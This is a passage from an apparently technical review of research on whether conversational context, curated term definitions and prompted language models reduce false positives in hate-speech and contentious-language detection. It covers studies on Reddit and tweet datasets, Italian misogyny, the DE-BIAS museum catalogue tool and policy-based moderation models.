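- BART, a model with two parts, reads the earlier message with one part and the text with the other. The second part can consult the first as it works.
- Context-Embed compresses the earlier message into a single vector and places it before the text as if it were one extra word.

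The tasks used the Contextual Abuse Dataset, Yu and colleagues' dataset of Reddit comments, 4,949 of the tweets relabelled by Menini and colleagues, and a new set of 5,357 French tweets labelled for hate speech and stereotypes about immigrants. The context was either the parent post or the first post in the thread. The table gives F1 for the harmful class as a percentage.

| Method and context | Contextual Abuse Dataset | Reddit hate | Relabelled tweets | French hate | French stereotypes |
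| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 50.3 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| Concatenation, parent | 48.2 | 50.6 | 56.2 | 15.0 | 37.8 |
| Concatenation, first post | 45.6 | – | 58.0 | 2.6 | 28.4 |
| BART, parent | 48.8 | 55.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| BART, first post | 46.2 | – | 46.7 | 60.2 | 49.7 |
| Context-Embed, parent | 56.4 | 48.9 | 33.1 | 64.2 | 43.1 |
| Context-Embed, first post | 55.3 | – | 37.2 | 55.8 | 41.6 |

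No method was best on every dataset. Concatenation was usually no better than the text alone. Context-Embed improved on it by about six points on the Contextual Abuse Dataset but did far worse on the relabelled tweets. Bourgeade and colleagues conclude that researchers should move beyond concatenation.

The table has no results for BART or Context-Embed without context, so it is unclear whether context caused the improvements. They could also come from the architecture or the model's earlier training. This is a particular concern for French hate speech, where the text-only classifier scored 13.2 and had probably failed to learn the task. A gain of 51 points over that score is weak evidence that the parent supplied the missing information.

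F1 also doesn't separate false positives from misses. The best evidence on false positives comes from an error analysis of the 5,392 test comments in the Contextual Abuse Dataset. Bourgeade and colleagues compared four versions of Context-Embed, which were given the parent, the first post, both, or a placeholder instead of context. All four versions flagged the same 207 non-abusive comments, about 5% of the non-abusive total. Slurs and politically charged words were common among the shared errors, which suggests that the classifiers still relied on particular words regardless of the conversation.

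### How much context could help at most

One explanation for the weak results is that few posts depend on their context. Let *d* be the share of posts that do, and *b* the share of these that a classifier already gets right from the text alone. If context allowed it to get all of them right and changed nothing else, its accuracy would rise by

*d*(1 − *b*) ≤ *d*.

With *d* at 5.2%, as in the small Wikipedia test, perfect use of context adds at most 5.2 points of accuracy. A real classifier would correct only some of these errors and might make new ones elsewhere. If it corrects a share *r* of all context-dependent posts and spoils a share *e* of the others, the gain is

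*dr* − (1 − *d*)*e*.

When *r* is one third, the first term is 1.7 points. The gain disappears if the extra text leads the classifier to misjudge 1.8% of the other posts.

This limit applies to accuracy, but F1 can change much more. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels people gave the 250 Wikipedia comments without context would be 94.8% accurate against the labels made with context. But only 7 of the 11 comments it flagged would be toxic, and it would find only 7 of the 16 toxic comments. Its precision would be 64%, its recall 44% and its F1 0.52, so perfect use of context would raise F1 by 0.48. The rarity of context-dependent posts therefore does not explain why F1 barely moved in most tests. A better explanation is that the training sets contained too few of these posts for classifiers to learn from, and that some changed labels were noise that no classifier could predict.

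Xenos and colleagues tested the effect of rarity. They ran Perspective on their 10,000 posts with and without the parent attached and compared its scores with the labels made in context. Attaching the parent made no visible difference across all posts, but it reduced the average error on posts whose toxicity score had shifted by at least 0.2 between the two groups of annotators. The error on those posts was still high, and this measure does not distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low.

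### Predicting which posts need context

Because context-dependent posts are rare, Xenos and colleagues proposed a separate task, context-sensitivity estimation, to find them automatically. They defined a post's sensitivity as

δ = *s*<sub>without</sub> − *s*<sub>with</sub>,

where each *s* is the share of annotators in that group who called the post toxic. In one example, somebody asks whether an attendant who had to pump petrol for a gay man should be able to refuse. Of the annotators who saw only this, 60% called it toxic. None did after seeing that it answered an argument about bakers and petrol stations, so δ is 0.6.

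Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to predict δ from the post alone. Its AUC for telling context-sensitive posts from the rest was 80.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Simply attaching the parent post did not improve the predictions. The researchers suggest that a reply such as "NO!!" is enough on its own to show that its meaning depends on context.

They then had the model choose 250 posts from the two million in Civil Comments. New annotators labelled these with the parent in view, and 39.6% counted as context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 random posts. These shares are higher than the 5.3% above because a post can count as sensitive without its majority label changing. Developers could use such a model to find more useful training examples, and operators could use it to decide when a moderator should read the thread, which takes time and is often unnecessary.

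### Irrelevant and distracting messages

The message that explains a post is not always its parent. People often respond to something further up the thread, and Twitter threads can have gaps where users have deleted tweets. In the French tweets, hate speech tended to answer the parent directly, while stereotypes more often referred to the first post. The Facebook study's results also fit this explanation, since context helped when people had picked out the relevant messages, which a deployed system would have to find itself.

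Even a relevant parent comment can mislead a classifier if it is joined to the reply as a single input. If someone answers a racist insult with "please stop", the joined text contains the insult, and a classifier that relies on single words may flag the reply. A system that encodes the two messages separately can at least learn who wrote which words. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that joining the conversation to the text lowered F1 on all six collections they tested, in one case from 0.803 to 0.669.

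They attribute this partly to length, because BERT accepts a limited amount of text and adding a long conversation can cut off some of the input. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because Bourgeade and colleagues shortened only the context and still saw no consistent benefit from concatenation. They also found no correlation between input length and the classifiers' predictions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

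Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) report in *Context Matters* that context substantially improved detection on 153,144 replies to tweets. But the labels came from Perspective, which does not see what a text is replying to, so a classifier could not score higher by understanding the conversation. The best result, an F1 of 0.91, came from a simple classifier that used word counts and other statistics about both tweets. Some of these statistics, such as how negative the reply's wording is, describe the reply itself and are not conversational context.

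A fairer test of whether the parent helps is to compare classifiers that read only the reply's text with classifiers that read both texts. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that 16% of the replies in the test data were abusive, as in the whole collection.

| Classifier | Precision, reply only → with parent | Recall, reply only → with parent | False-positive rate, reply only → with parent |
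| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 67% → 53% | 85% → 84% | 8% → 14% |
| Support vector machine | 68% → 59% | 84% → 82% | 8% → 11% |
| Random forest | 96% → 71% | 74% → 75% | 0.6% → 6% |
| BERT | 84% → 83% | 59% → 61% | 2.2% → 2.4% |

The parent's text increased false positives for every classifier, though only slightly for BERT. The first three classifiers count words without regard to order, so they have trouble distinguishing an insult in the parent from one in the reply. Since the labels did not take the parent into account, the experiment shows how extra text can mislead a classifier, but not how often context would have corrected a mistaken label.

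Developers can also use a language model to supply background knowledge instead of earlier messages. Brook and Markov had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, write a short explanation of the people, events and implied meanings in each of 21,480 tweets. A classifier given only the tweet had a macro-F1 of 0.72. Appending the explanation to the tweet raised this to 0.73, and encoding it separately raised it to 0.75. Context-Embed scored 0.71, and Gemini scored 0.70 when prompted to classify the tweets itself. The small advantage of separate encoding matches some of the results for conversations, but this test included no earlier messages.

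Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) trained four multilingual encoders on 7,388 pairs of English and Danish posts in the most recent study, *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*. Annotators labelled each reply as hateful or not, constructive or not, and agreeing or disagreeing with the parent post. The table gives F1 for hateful replies and average F1 for the agreement labels.

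| Encoder | Hateful replies, reply only → with parent | Agreement, reply only → with parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.72 |
| Multilingual-E5-large | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.69 → 0.67 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.55 → 0.37 | 0.66 → 0.68 |

For hateful replies, adding the parent improved one encoder slightly and made the other three worse. These scores do not show how much of the change came from false positives. For agreement, adding the parent raised F1 by at most two points, which is more surprising because a reader needs the parent to know what a reply agrees with. The encoders probably relied mainly on wording in the reply that tends to signal agreement or disagreement, and made little use of the parent.

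All the classifiers in these comparisons had to learn how a comment relates to its parent message from a limited set of labelled examples. A large prompted model has already learned much more about how conversations work, so it may make better use of the parent message. The results for encoders don't show whether it would, or whether any improvement would come from fewer false positives or fewer misses.

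## Checking a flagged word against a curated definition

A developer can give a system a written definition of a word as context, instead of earlier messages. The definition explains what makes the word derogatory and when it is harmless. The system uses a keyword list to flag the word, and a model then compares the passage with the definition to decide whether to keep the flag.

### Disambiguation as a task

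Disambiguation means deciding which sense of a word is in use in a given passage. For harmful language, the input has three parts: the passage *x*, the term *t* that occurs in it, and a description *d* of the term's senses, or at least of the derogatory one. The output is one of two labels:

f(*x*, *t*, *d*) ∈ {derogatory, neutral}.

Most of the classifiers in earlier sections judge a whole text, with no indication of which word matters or why. Disambiguation has the narrower job of reviewing flags that a keyword list has already raised. It can remove false positives, but it can also remove correct flags by mistake, and it can't find harmful text that the list missed. Adding it to a list therefore leaves recall the same or lowers it.

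A derogatory word doesn't always make a text harmful. In one Italian tweet, somebody asks a friend how she can call herself a whale when she is beautiful. "Whale" has its insulting sense here, but the tweet is kind. A system that correctly identifies a word's sense still has to determine how the writer is using it.

### Whales and cetaceans in Italian tweets

Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *PejorativITy*, tested disambiguation as a first step towards detecting misogyny. They chose 24 Italian words that have an ordinary meaning but also serve as insults for women, such as "balena" (a whale, or a fat woman) and "gallina" (a chicken, or a stupid woman). The words came from ten native speakers, earlier datasets and Shutterstock's list. The researchers then collected 50 tweets for each word and labelled each of the 1,200 tweets for whether the word was pejorative and whether the tweet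 was misogynous.

| | Misogynous | Not misogynous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word is pejorative | 391 | 190 |
| Word is neutral | 6 | 613 |

A keyword list of the 24 words would flag every tweet in the collection, and about 33% of those flags would be correct. If a perfect disambiguator removed the neutral uses, precision would rise to 67%, and the system would miss only six of the 397 misogynous tweets. Most of the remaining false flags would be tweets that report what somebody else said or insult a man. These percentages apply only to this collection, which the researchers balanced between neutral and non-neutral uses of the words.

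People also found it hard to tell whether a word was pejorative. In a pilot without guidelines, two groups of three annotators had agreement scores of 0.48 and 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With guidelines, all six annotators together scored 0.53 on the 50 most disputed tweets. A single expert then labelled the corpus.

Muti and colleagues trained two copies of AlBERTo, a contextual encoder for Italian tweets. The first copy learned to judge the word. The second learned to judge whether the tweet was misogynous, with the first copy's verdict built into its input in one of two ways:

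- Concatenation adds a sentence to the end of the tweet, such as "the word balena is not pejorative".
- Substitution replaces the ambiguous word with an unambiguous one. A harmless "balena" becomes "cetaceo" (cetacean), and an insulting one becomes "grassa" (fat).

The test set had 96 tweets, 68 of them not misogynous. The last two columns below are calculated from the published F1 scores.

| Input to the second model | Macro F1 | False positives, as published | False positives implied by F1 | Recall implied by F1 |
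| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweet alone | 0.68 | 25 | 17 | 62% |
| Concatenation | 0.75 | 16 | 18 | 84% |
| Substitution | 0.77 | 21 | 15 | 81% |
| Substitution, using the annotator's labels for the word | 0.87 | – | 7 | 87% |

The published counts support Muti and colleagues' conclusion that disambiguation reduces false positives, but they are inconsistent with the paper's F1 scores. A classifier with 25 false positives on these tweets could not have an F1 above 0.775 for the non-misogynous class, and the paper reports 0.79. The F1 scores are averages over three training runs, while the counts may come from only one. If the averages are right, most of the improvement came from detecting more of the misogynous tweets, and false positives hardly changed.

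The last row suggests that better disambiguation could reduce false positives. When the second model received the annotator's own judgement of each word, the implied number fell to about 7. The first model, with a macro F1 of 0.82, was not accurate enough to produce that gain.

Neither method changed the number of false positives much on two older collections of Italian tweets. In the 2018 collection, the number stayed at 107 with concatenation and rose to 112 with substitution. In the 2020 collection, it fell from 127 to 126 with concatenation and to 121 with substitution. Only 34 of the 1,000 test tweets from 2018 contained any of the 24 words, so at least 73 of the 107 false positives were in tweets with no word to disambiguate.

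Some of the remaining errors came from the method. "Balena" can also be a form of the verb "to flash", and the program inserted both harmless replacements even when only one fitted. When the first model mistook an insult for a neutral use, the second model could misclassify a tweet that it had classified correctly without help. With concatenation, most errors involved reported misogyny, another instance of the use-mention problem.

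The researchers also looked at how training changed the encoder's representation of a word. An encoder turns each occurrence of a word into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. Before training, "acida" (sour, or peevish) had an average similarity of 0.31 to an unambiguous insult, whether the tweet used it as an insult or not. After training on labelled examples, the similarity was 0.53 in insulting uses and 0.23 in neutral ones, which suggests the encoder had learned to separate the two senses of this word.

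Language models need no such training, but those from 2023 were unreliable without a description of the word's possible meanings. Muti and colleagues asked three small models what each word meant in its tweet. Two mostly replied that the word meant itself. Mistral did better, but it interpreted "cozza" (a mussel, or an ugly woman) as an expression of amazement at somebody's beauty.

### From a museum glossary to the DE-BIAS vocabulary

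Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues' tool for catalogue records supplies the missing description. It comes from DE-BIAS, an EU-funded project of 2023 and 2024 on harmful language in the catalogues of museums, libraries and archives. Curators often keep catalogue text written decades ago. The project aimed to find outdated or derogatory terms in that text and explain to readers why they are a problem.

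Nesterov, Hollink and colleagues (2023) introduced the vocabulary's structure in *A Knowledge Graph of Contentious Terminology for Inclusive Representation of Cultural Heritage*. They started from *Words Matter*, a glossary by the Dutch National Museum of World Cultures, which explains the history of each problematic term and suggests how to use or replace it. Museum staff could read the glossary, but software could not link it to the records containing the terms.

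Nesterov and colleagues turned the glossary into a knowledge graph, a database of linked statements, with 75 English and 83 Dutch terms. It stores each word, the discussion of why it is contentious, and the suggestions as separate items. This matters because the same word can be a problem in one entry and a recommended alternative in another. "Contentious" is broader than "derogatory" because it also covers outdated names and one-sided expressions.

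The same researchers had already built a corpus of historical newspaper passages, in which crowd workers labelled whether a term was contentious. A classifier can learn from these labelled examples, while the graph records experts' reasons. A follow-up study, *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (2023), looked for the terms in open datasets and found that searches for ambiguous ones also return harmless uses.

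DE-BIAS kept the division between terms, issues and suggestions and extended coverage to 687 terms in English, Dutch, French, German and Italian. Its compilers drew on more than 100 glossaries and publications and focused on migration and colonial history, gender and sexual identity, and ethnic and religious identity. The entries for "race", "native" and "queer" still cite *Words Matter*.

The team also held 12 sessions with communities that the terms describe. Participants received about €200 to €300 each, and a community liaison received €4,320 for six months. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues acknowledge they could not afford to have every community review every term in every language.

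The compilers also marked about a quarter of the terms as ambiguous, meaning that the term has a harmless use as well as a contentious one. DE-BIAS describes these decisions as the result of mediation and compromise. They greatly affect the number of false positives, because the tool uses the language model to check only ambiguous terms and flags the others wherever they occur outside a name.

Some words were too difficult to classify even with a description. The English edition of DE-BIAS (2024) marks terms such as "queen" and "root" with an asterisk and excludes them from automatic detection, because these terms produced frequent false positives and catalogue records often lacked the information needed to judge them.

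### The steps of the tool

Menis and Liartis (2024), in *Report on the functionality of the DE-BIAS tool*, describe how the program processes a record. The later paper adds some refinements, including compound splitting for Dutch. In its final form, the tool works as follows:

1. It splits compound words in German and Dutch. A German entry for "Rasse" (race) could then match "Menschenrasse" (human race), but also "Rassehund" (pedigree dog).
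2. It lemmatises each word, taking account of the word's role in the sentence. In "a colored photograph", for example, "colored" may be a form of the verb "to color" rather than the old term for Black people.
3. It compares the results with the vocabulary and accepts only exact matches, so "race" does not match "trace". For a term of several words, such as "missing link", every word must match in the right order.
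4. It discards matches that are part of a proper name. "Sordo", for instance, is Italian for "deaf" but also a surname.
5. It sends each remaining match of an ambiguous term to a language model, along with the passage and the vocabulary's description of the problem. If the model answers "yes", the flag stays.

Step 4 discards matches within the names of people, places, organisations, historical events and works of art. This prevents many false positives, but it can also remove correct flags. If a painting's title contains a slur and the program recognises the title as a name, it discards the match, even though old titles are among the places a museum would most want to find such words.

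The developers chose a language model for step 5 because they had too few labelled examples to train an encoder. Menis and Liartis estimate that an encoder would need tens, if not hundreds, of examples for each term. At 50 examples each, the roughly 170 ambiguous terms would require about 8,500 labelled passages. A prompted model needs only one description per term, and the developers can add a new term without retraining.

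In the 2024 version, the tool also dropped a flag if the model gave an unclear or invalid answer. Operators could reverse this default, which favoured precision over recall. The developers also turned off the model's random variation, so the same record always received the same verdict.

### "Race" in two catalogue entries

The DE-BIAS entry for "race" describes the division of humanity into groups by physical features, and the hierarchies that European scientists of the 18th and 19th centuries built on that division. The entry advises against using the word for people but permits it for animals and plants. The table below follows two invented catalogue entries through the tool, assuming every step works as intended.

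| Step | "Spectators at the bicycle races, Ghent, 1911" | "Plaster masks illustrating the races of Sumatra, 1911" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compound splitting | Not used for English | Not used for English |
| Lemmatising | "races" becomes "race" | "races" becomes "race" |
| Exact matching | Match | Match |
| Removal of names | "Ghent" is a name, but "races" is not, so the match stays | "Sumatra" is a name, but "races" is not, so the match stays |
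| Language model | "No": the tool drops the flag | "Yes": the tool keeps the flag |

A keyword list alone would flag both entries. Only the last step separates them, and the description provides only part of the information the model needs for that step. The description doesn't mention contests of speed, so the model must have learned that meaning of "race" in earlier training and must recognise that the description doesn't apply to it.

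Other records would depend on a different step. A photograph of the lighthouse at Cape Race, Newfoundland, should lose its flag when the tool removes names. For "a hardy race of mountain sheep", the advice about animals would determine the result if the prompt included it. The prompt in the 2024 report contains only the description of the problem, but according to the later paper, the model also receives the usage notes.

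A subject heading that is just the word "Race" is much harder to judge because the model receives only the field in which the term occurs, not the rest of the record or a picture of the object. Rose and Liartis, in *How to use the DE-BIAS tool*, warn that a flag can be reasonable given the text of one field but prove wrong when a curator looks at the object.

Some descriptions also help more than others. The entry for "native" says that the word needs care when it refers to people but not when it refers to animals, plants or things, and a model can apply that rule to a passage. The entry for "queer" explains that many people have reclaimed the word while others still use it as a slur, and recommends following people's own preferences. A catalogue record seldom reveals those preferences, so even an excellent description may not give the model enough information to judge how the word is used.

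### The gain in precision

To test the tool, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues searched for the terms in five million records from Europeana, an online platform for European heritage collections. For terms they didn't find there, they took texts from sources such as Wikipedia and online dictionaries. In a few cases, they had ChatGPT write examples, which experts reviewed. The finished set has about 3,700 texts.

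In eight campaigns, 145 participants, including heritage professionals and members of affected communities, voted on whether the flags were right. They cast more than 10,000 votes on over 3,000 flags. When the votes for and against a flag differed by less than two, the organisers decided.

The researchers then ran the tool with and without its two filters. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, compressed to fit on one graphics card.

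| Filters in use | Precision | Characters per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 15,112 |
| Removal of names | 0.71 | 15,092 |
| Language model | 0.86 | 787 |
| Both | 0.87 | 813 |

The language model accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Removing names added only one point, partly because few of the test texts contained names that match a term. The researchers expect it to help more in fields that list creators and contributors. It also saves some time because it leaves fewer matches for the language model to check.

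The tool runs about 19 times more slowly with both filters than with neither. Processing the 690 million characters in the five million Europeana records would take about 13 hours without filters and almost ten days with both. That speed is acceptable for a catalogue, which changes slowly, but would be a serious obstacle for a busy social network using the same equipment.

### How many correct flags the filters lost

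Suppose the unfiltered tool raises 100 flags. At a precision of 0.70, 70 are correct and 30 are false. If the filters keep a share *a* of the correct flags and a share *b* of the false ones, the new precision is

70*a* / (70*a* + 30*b*) = 0.87.

Solving this gives *b* ≈ 0.35*a*. Since *a* cannot exceed 1, at most about 11 of the original 30 false flags remain, allowing for rounding, so the filters have removed at least 19. But they could have removed few or many of the correct flags and still reached the same precision.

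| Correct flags kept | Correct flags lost | False flags left | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 0 | 10.5 | 87% |
| 60 | 10 | 9.0 | 87% |
| 50 | 20 | 7.5 | 87% |
| 35 | 35 | 5.2 | 87% |

In every row, the filters were nearly three times as likely to keep a correct flag as a false one. Discarding flags at random would have left precision at 0.70, so the filters did distinguish between the two. The published figures don't show whether the tool lost none of the correct flags or half of them.

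The paper does not report recall. Its authors explain that they chose the test texts by searching for listed terms, so the set cannot be used to measure how much harmful language the vocabulary misses. However, they could have used the same data to report the share of correct flags that the filters kept. Calculating the unfiltered tool's precision of 0.70 already required a verdict on every flag, including those the filters later removed.

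The developers clearly expect some loss. Rose and Liartis advise users who think the tool filters out too much to turn the filters off. Both filters are off by default in the public web application but on by default in Europeana's test environment for new records.

False flags were a greater concern for the project than missed terms. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue that a large number of false flags would make users distrust the tool and take the real problems less seriously. If a museum uses the tool to show readers a note beside a term, missing one leaves the record unchanged. An operator that relies on flags to find abuse could weigh the two errors differently.

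### Differences between languages and models

The researchers also tested seven language models, with both filters in use. The table shows the tool's precision with five of them.

| Language model | Dutch | English | German | French | Italian | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroLLM-9B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
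| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

French and Italian scored above 0.94 with every model, but this is weak evidence of the models' command of those languages, because few French and Italian terms in the vocabulary are ambiguous and the tool seldom consulted the language model. Dutch has many ambiguous terms, and the researchers suspect that the models were also trained on less Dutch. The paper doesn't report each language's precision without the language model, so it is unclear which languages the model helped most.

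The choice of model mattered more than its size. With EuroLLM-9B, overall precision was 0.73, only two points above the tool with no language model. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, reached 0.86, slightly less than the two best models with eight billion. All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the researchers could not run larger ones on their equipment. A newer model might well make fewer mistakes, but these results don't show how many fewer.

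### Beyond the test set

The precision of 0.87 may not hold for the records that Europeana publishes. The researchers included every term in the test set and kept the most common ones from dominating it. In a real catalogue, a few words may account for most of the flags, and precision would then depend mainly on how well the tool handles those words.

The tool has added more than 77,000 annotations to the 7.9 million older records it processed for Europeana, or about one per hundred records. An accurate filter could produce this low rate, but so could one that discards many correct flags.

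The tool also does not have to decide whether a cataloguer meant to insult anyone, because an outdated racial term may deserve an explanation even in a neutral description. On social media, a detector would still have to distinguish an attack from a quotation or a reclaimed use.

Heritage records raise a similar problem. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025), a heritage professional recalls a record in which someone called themselves a "Highland traveler", a term people now consider derogatory. Another participant wanted to keep certain terms in catalogue descriptions as evidence of trans history. A definition that explains why such a word is contentious today cannot establish what it meant to the person who chose it.

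A vocabulary also can't detect what a catalogue leaves out. In the community sessions, participants objected to records that omit same-sex relationships or describe a culture from an uninformed outsider's perspective, and such records may contain none of the listed terms.

### The missing comparison

A language model and a set of curated descriptions together raised precision from 0.71 to 0.87. It is unclear how much the descriptions contributed, because every prompt in the paper's appendix includes the description and the researchers report no run without it. Training alone may enable a model to distinguish "race" referring to people, which is contentious, from "race" referring to cycling, which is harmless.

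Measuring how much the descriptions help would require running the same model on the same passages with a prompt that names the term but omits the description. If precision stayed at 0.87 and the same number of correct flags remained, the descriptions would not have improved detection, though they would still be useful to human readers. The descriptions could also help with some terms and not others. A model probably needs little help with "race" and more with an outdated insult that it has rarely seen. Chance and Chang later tested the effect of written definitions directly, on social media posts that contain slurs.

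## Whether written definitions improve a language model's judgement

The museum tool's results don't show how much the vocabulary's descriptions helped, but other researchers have compared the same model's judgements with and without a written definition. The effect varies with the model and the definition, and better scores have not always come with fewer false positives.

### Policy as prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation in which an operator puts its rules in the prompt and a language model applies them to each text. A trained classifier learns only from examples that annotators have labelled according to the rules. If the operator decides to allow people to quote a slur in order to condemn it, it can add a sentence to the prompt instead of having annotators relabel the affected examples and developers retrain a classifier.

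The drawback is that the model's verdicts depend on how the policy is worded. With a large labelled dataset, some misunderstandings of the rules can average out, which doesn't happen with a prompt. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested the effect of wording with GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests, rewriting the policy in several styles without changing its meaning. A version with sections and bullet points was the most accurate, and a wordy version was the least. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had almost the same average accuracy (78.9% and 79.0%) but gave different verdicts on some requests. An operator who tidies up a policy could therefore change which people are flagged without seeing any change in accuracy.

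Several developers now offer open models trained to apply whatever policy they receive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two that take a policy and a text and return a verdict with their reasoning. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists Mistral's Shieldstral as another, unlike Qwen3Guard, which has a built-in policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that accepts a custom policy and can answer at once or reason first.

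Training a model to apply written policies does not guarantee accuracy. OpenAI tested its models on texts that each came with several policies, and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that its models are too slow and costly to run on everything a platform publishes. In some areas, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines.

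### Supplied definitions and prior knowledge

A language model has learned some notion of hate speech before it receives a definition. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested how much definitions affect a model's answers by supplying wrong ones. In one test, they asked models to sort posts from HateXplain into hate speech, offensive and normal, but swapped the definitions among the three labels. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

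GPT-4 scored 0.42 with the correct definitions and an average of 0.27 over the five wrong arrangements. If it had ignored the definitions, its score would have stayed at 0.42. If it had followed them exactly, its scores over all six arrangements would have summed to zero, because its sample contained equal numbers of each label. The average over the five wrong arrangements would then have been

−0.42 / 5 ≈ −0.08.

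The actual figure is closer to 0.42, so GPT-4 seems to have relied more on what it already associated with the labels. Mohammadi and colleagues put more weight on the drop and conclude that models generally prioritize the definitions in the prompt, but Llama 3's score fell only from 0.21 to 0.17. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) compares three definitions of hate speech and concludes that models rely more on their internal knowledge than on the definition.

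Correct definitions change a model's verdicts but don't always improve them. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested many wordings on three small, older models. On HateCheck, Llama 3 had a macro-F1 of 0.85 with no definition and at most 0.80 with any of the paper's definitions. With a definition, it missed fewer hateful sentences but flagged more harmless ones. Mistral flagged fewer harmless sentences when given a definition.

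The definition's content also matters. When Melis and colleagues told Mistral that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, its error rate on misleading harmless sentences fell from 34.8% without a definition to 23.3%, but its error rate on hateful sentences with disguised spellings rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. The exception may have made the model more lenient in general, rather than better at recognising which sentences the exception covered.

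### Vocabularies built from Wiktionary

*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) applied curated descriptions to social media posts in English, French and Greek. The team, which includes two of the museum tool's developers, started with terms that Wiktionary's editors had marked as derogatory, offensive or vulgar, and removed those that do not demean a group.

| | Terms collected | Terms kept |
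| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 11,310 | 3,904 |
| French | 3,749 | 1,644 |
| Greek | 965 | 288 |

Native speakers filtered the Greek terms, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, filtered the English and French ones. Claude also merged the dictionary definitions of each term into a description of when the term is and isn't offensive. The entry for the b-word, for example, covers its use as an insult, as a word for a female dog and as an affectionate term among friends. Two legal experts reviewed the whole Greek vocabulary and a tenth of the English and French ones, and were satisfied with over 90% of the entries. Wiktionary can lag behind usage, so some descriptions treated reclaimed uses of the t-slur as derogatory, and the researchers corrected these where they could.

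The system has two pipelines, which run side by side:

- The term-based pipeline looks for listed terms in the lemmatised text. When it finds one, a language model receives the text and the term's description, works out which meaning applies and decides whether the use is hateful. If the meaning is hard to determine, the prompt tells the model to favour a harmless one.
- The term-free pipeline gives a language model the text and a general definition of hate speech, without the vocabulary.

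The system flags a text if either pipeline does, so adding the vocabulary to the term-free pipeline can create new flags but never remove one. The museum tool's language model, by contrast, can only remove flags.

Even with a description in the prompt, the first version of the term-based pipeline tended to flag every use of a listed term, including harmless ones. Liartis and colleagues then had the model identify the term's meaning before judging it, which seemed to help. Both pipelines also flagged quotations, particularly news headlines, until the researchers added an instruction not to. They report no figures for either change, but the results suggest that a description may need accompanying instructions on how to use it.

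### More hateful tweets found, but no fewer false positives

To test the system, 18 volunteers from organisations working on online safety and related issues labelled 1,600 tweets: 600 in English, 400 in French and 600 in Greek. Three people judged each tweet, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The study's definition of hate speech includes derogatory words for a group of people even when the writer is not addressing a member of that group, as when someone tells a friend not to be a "sissy".

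The table compares the term-free pipeline with the full system, using the majority label. The large model is Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the small ones are versions of Llama with eight billion parameters. The false-positive rates are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures for precision, recall and the share of hateful tweets.

| Language and model | Recall, term-free → both | Precision, term-free → both | False-positive rate, term-free → both |
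| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, large | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 6% → 8% |
| English, small | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.82 | 12% → 18% |
| French, large | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 4% → 4% |
| French, small | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 5% → 7% |
| Greek, large | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 17% → 19% |
| Greek, small | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 8% → 12% |

In every row, the vocabulary helped the system find hateful tweets that the term-free prompt had missed. Of every 100 hateful English tweets, Claude caught 76 with the term-free prompt, 29 with the term-based prompt, and 89 with the two combined. Both prompts caught 16 of those 89, and only the term-based prompt caught 13. The design meant that false positives could not fall. With the small English model, adding the vocabulary caught four more of every 100 hateful tweets but wrongly flagged about six more of every 100 harmless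 ones.

Part of the gain in recall may come from the baseline prompt's narrower definition of hate speech. This term-free prompt excludes slurs unless they are directed at a person or group because of their identity, whereas the study's definition includes undirected slurs. Some of the tweets the model missed may be ones this prompt excluded. Liartis and colleagues also tried asking the term-free pipeline to look for inherently derogatory terms. They report a slight improvement, but not to the level of the full system, and don't give the scores.

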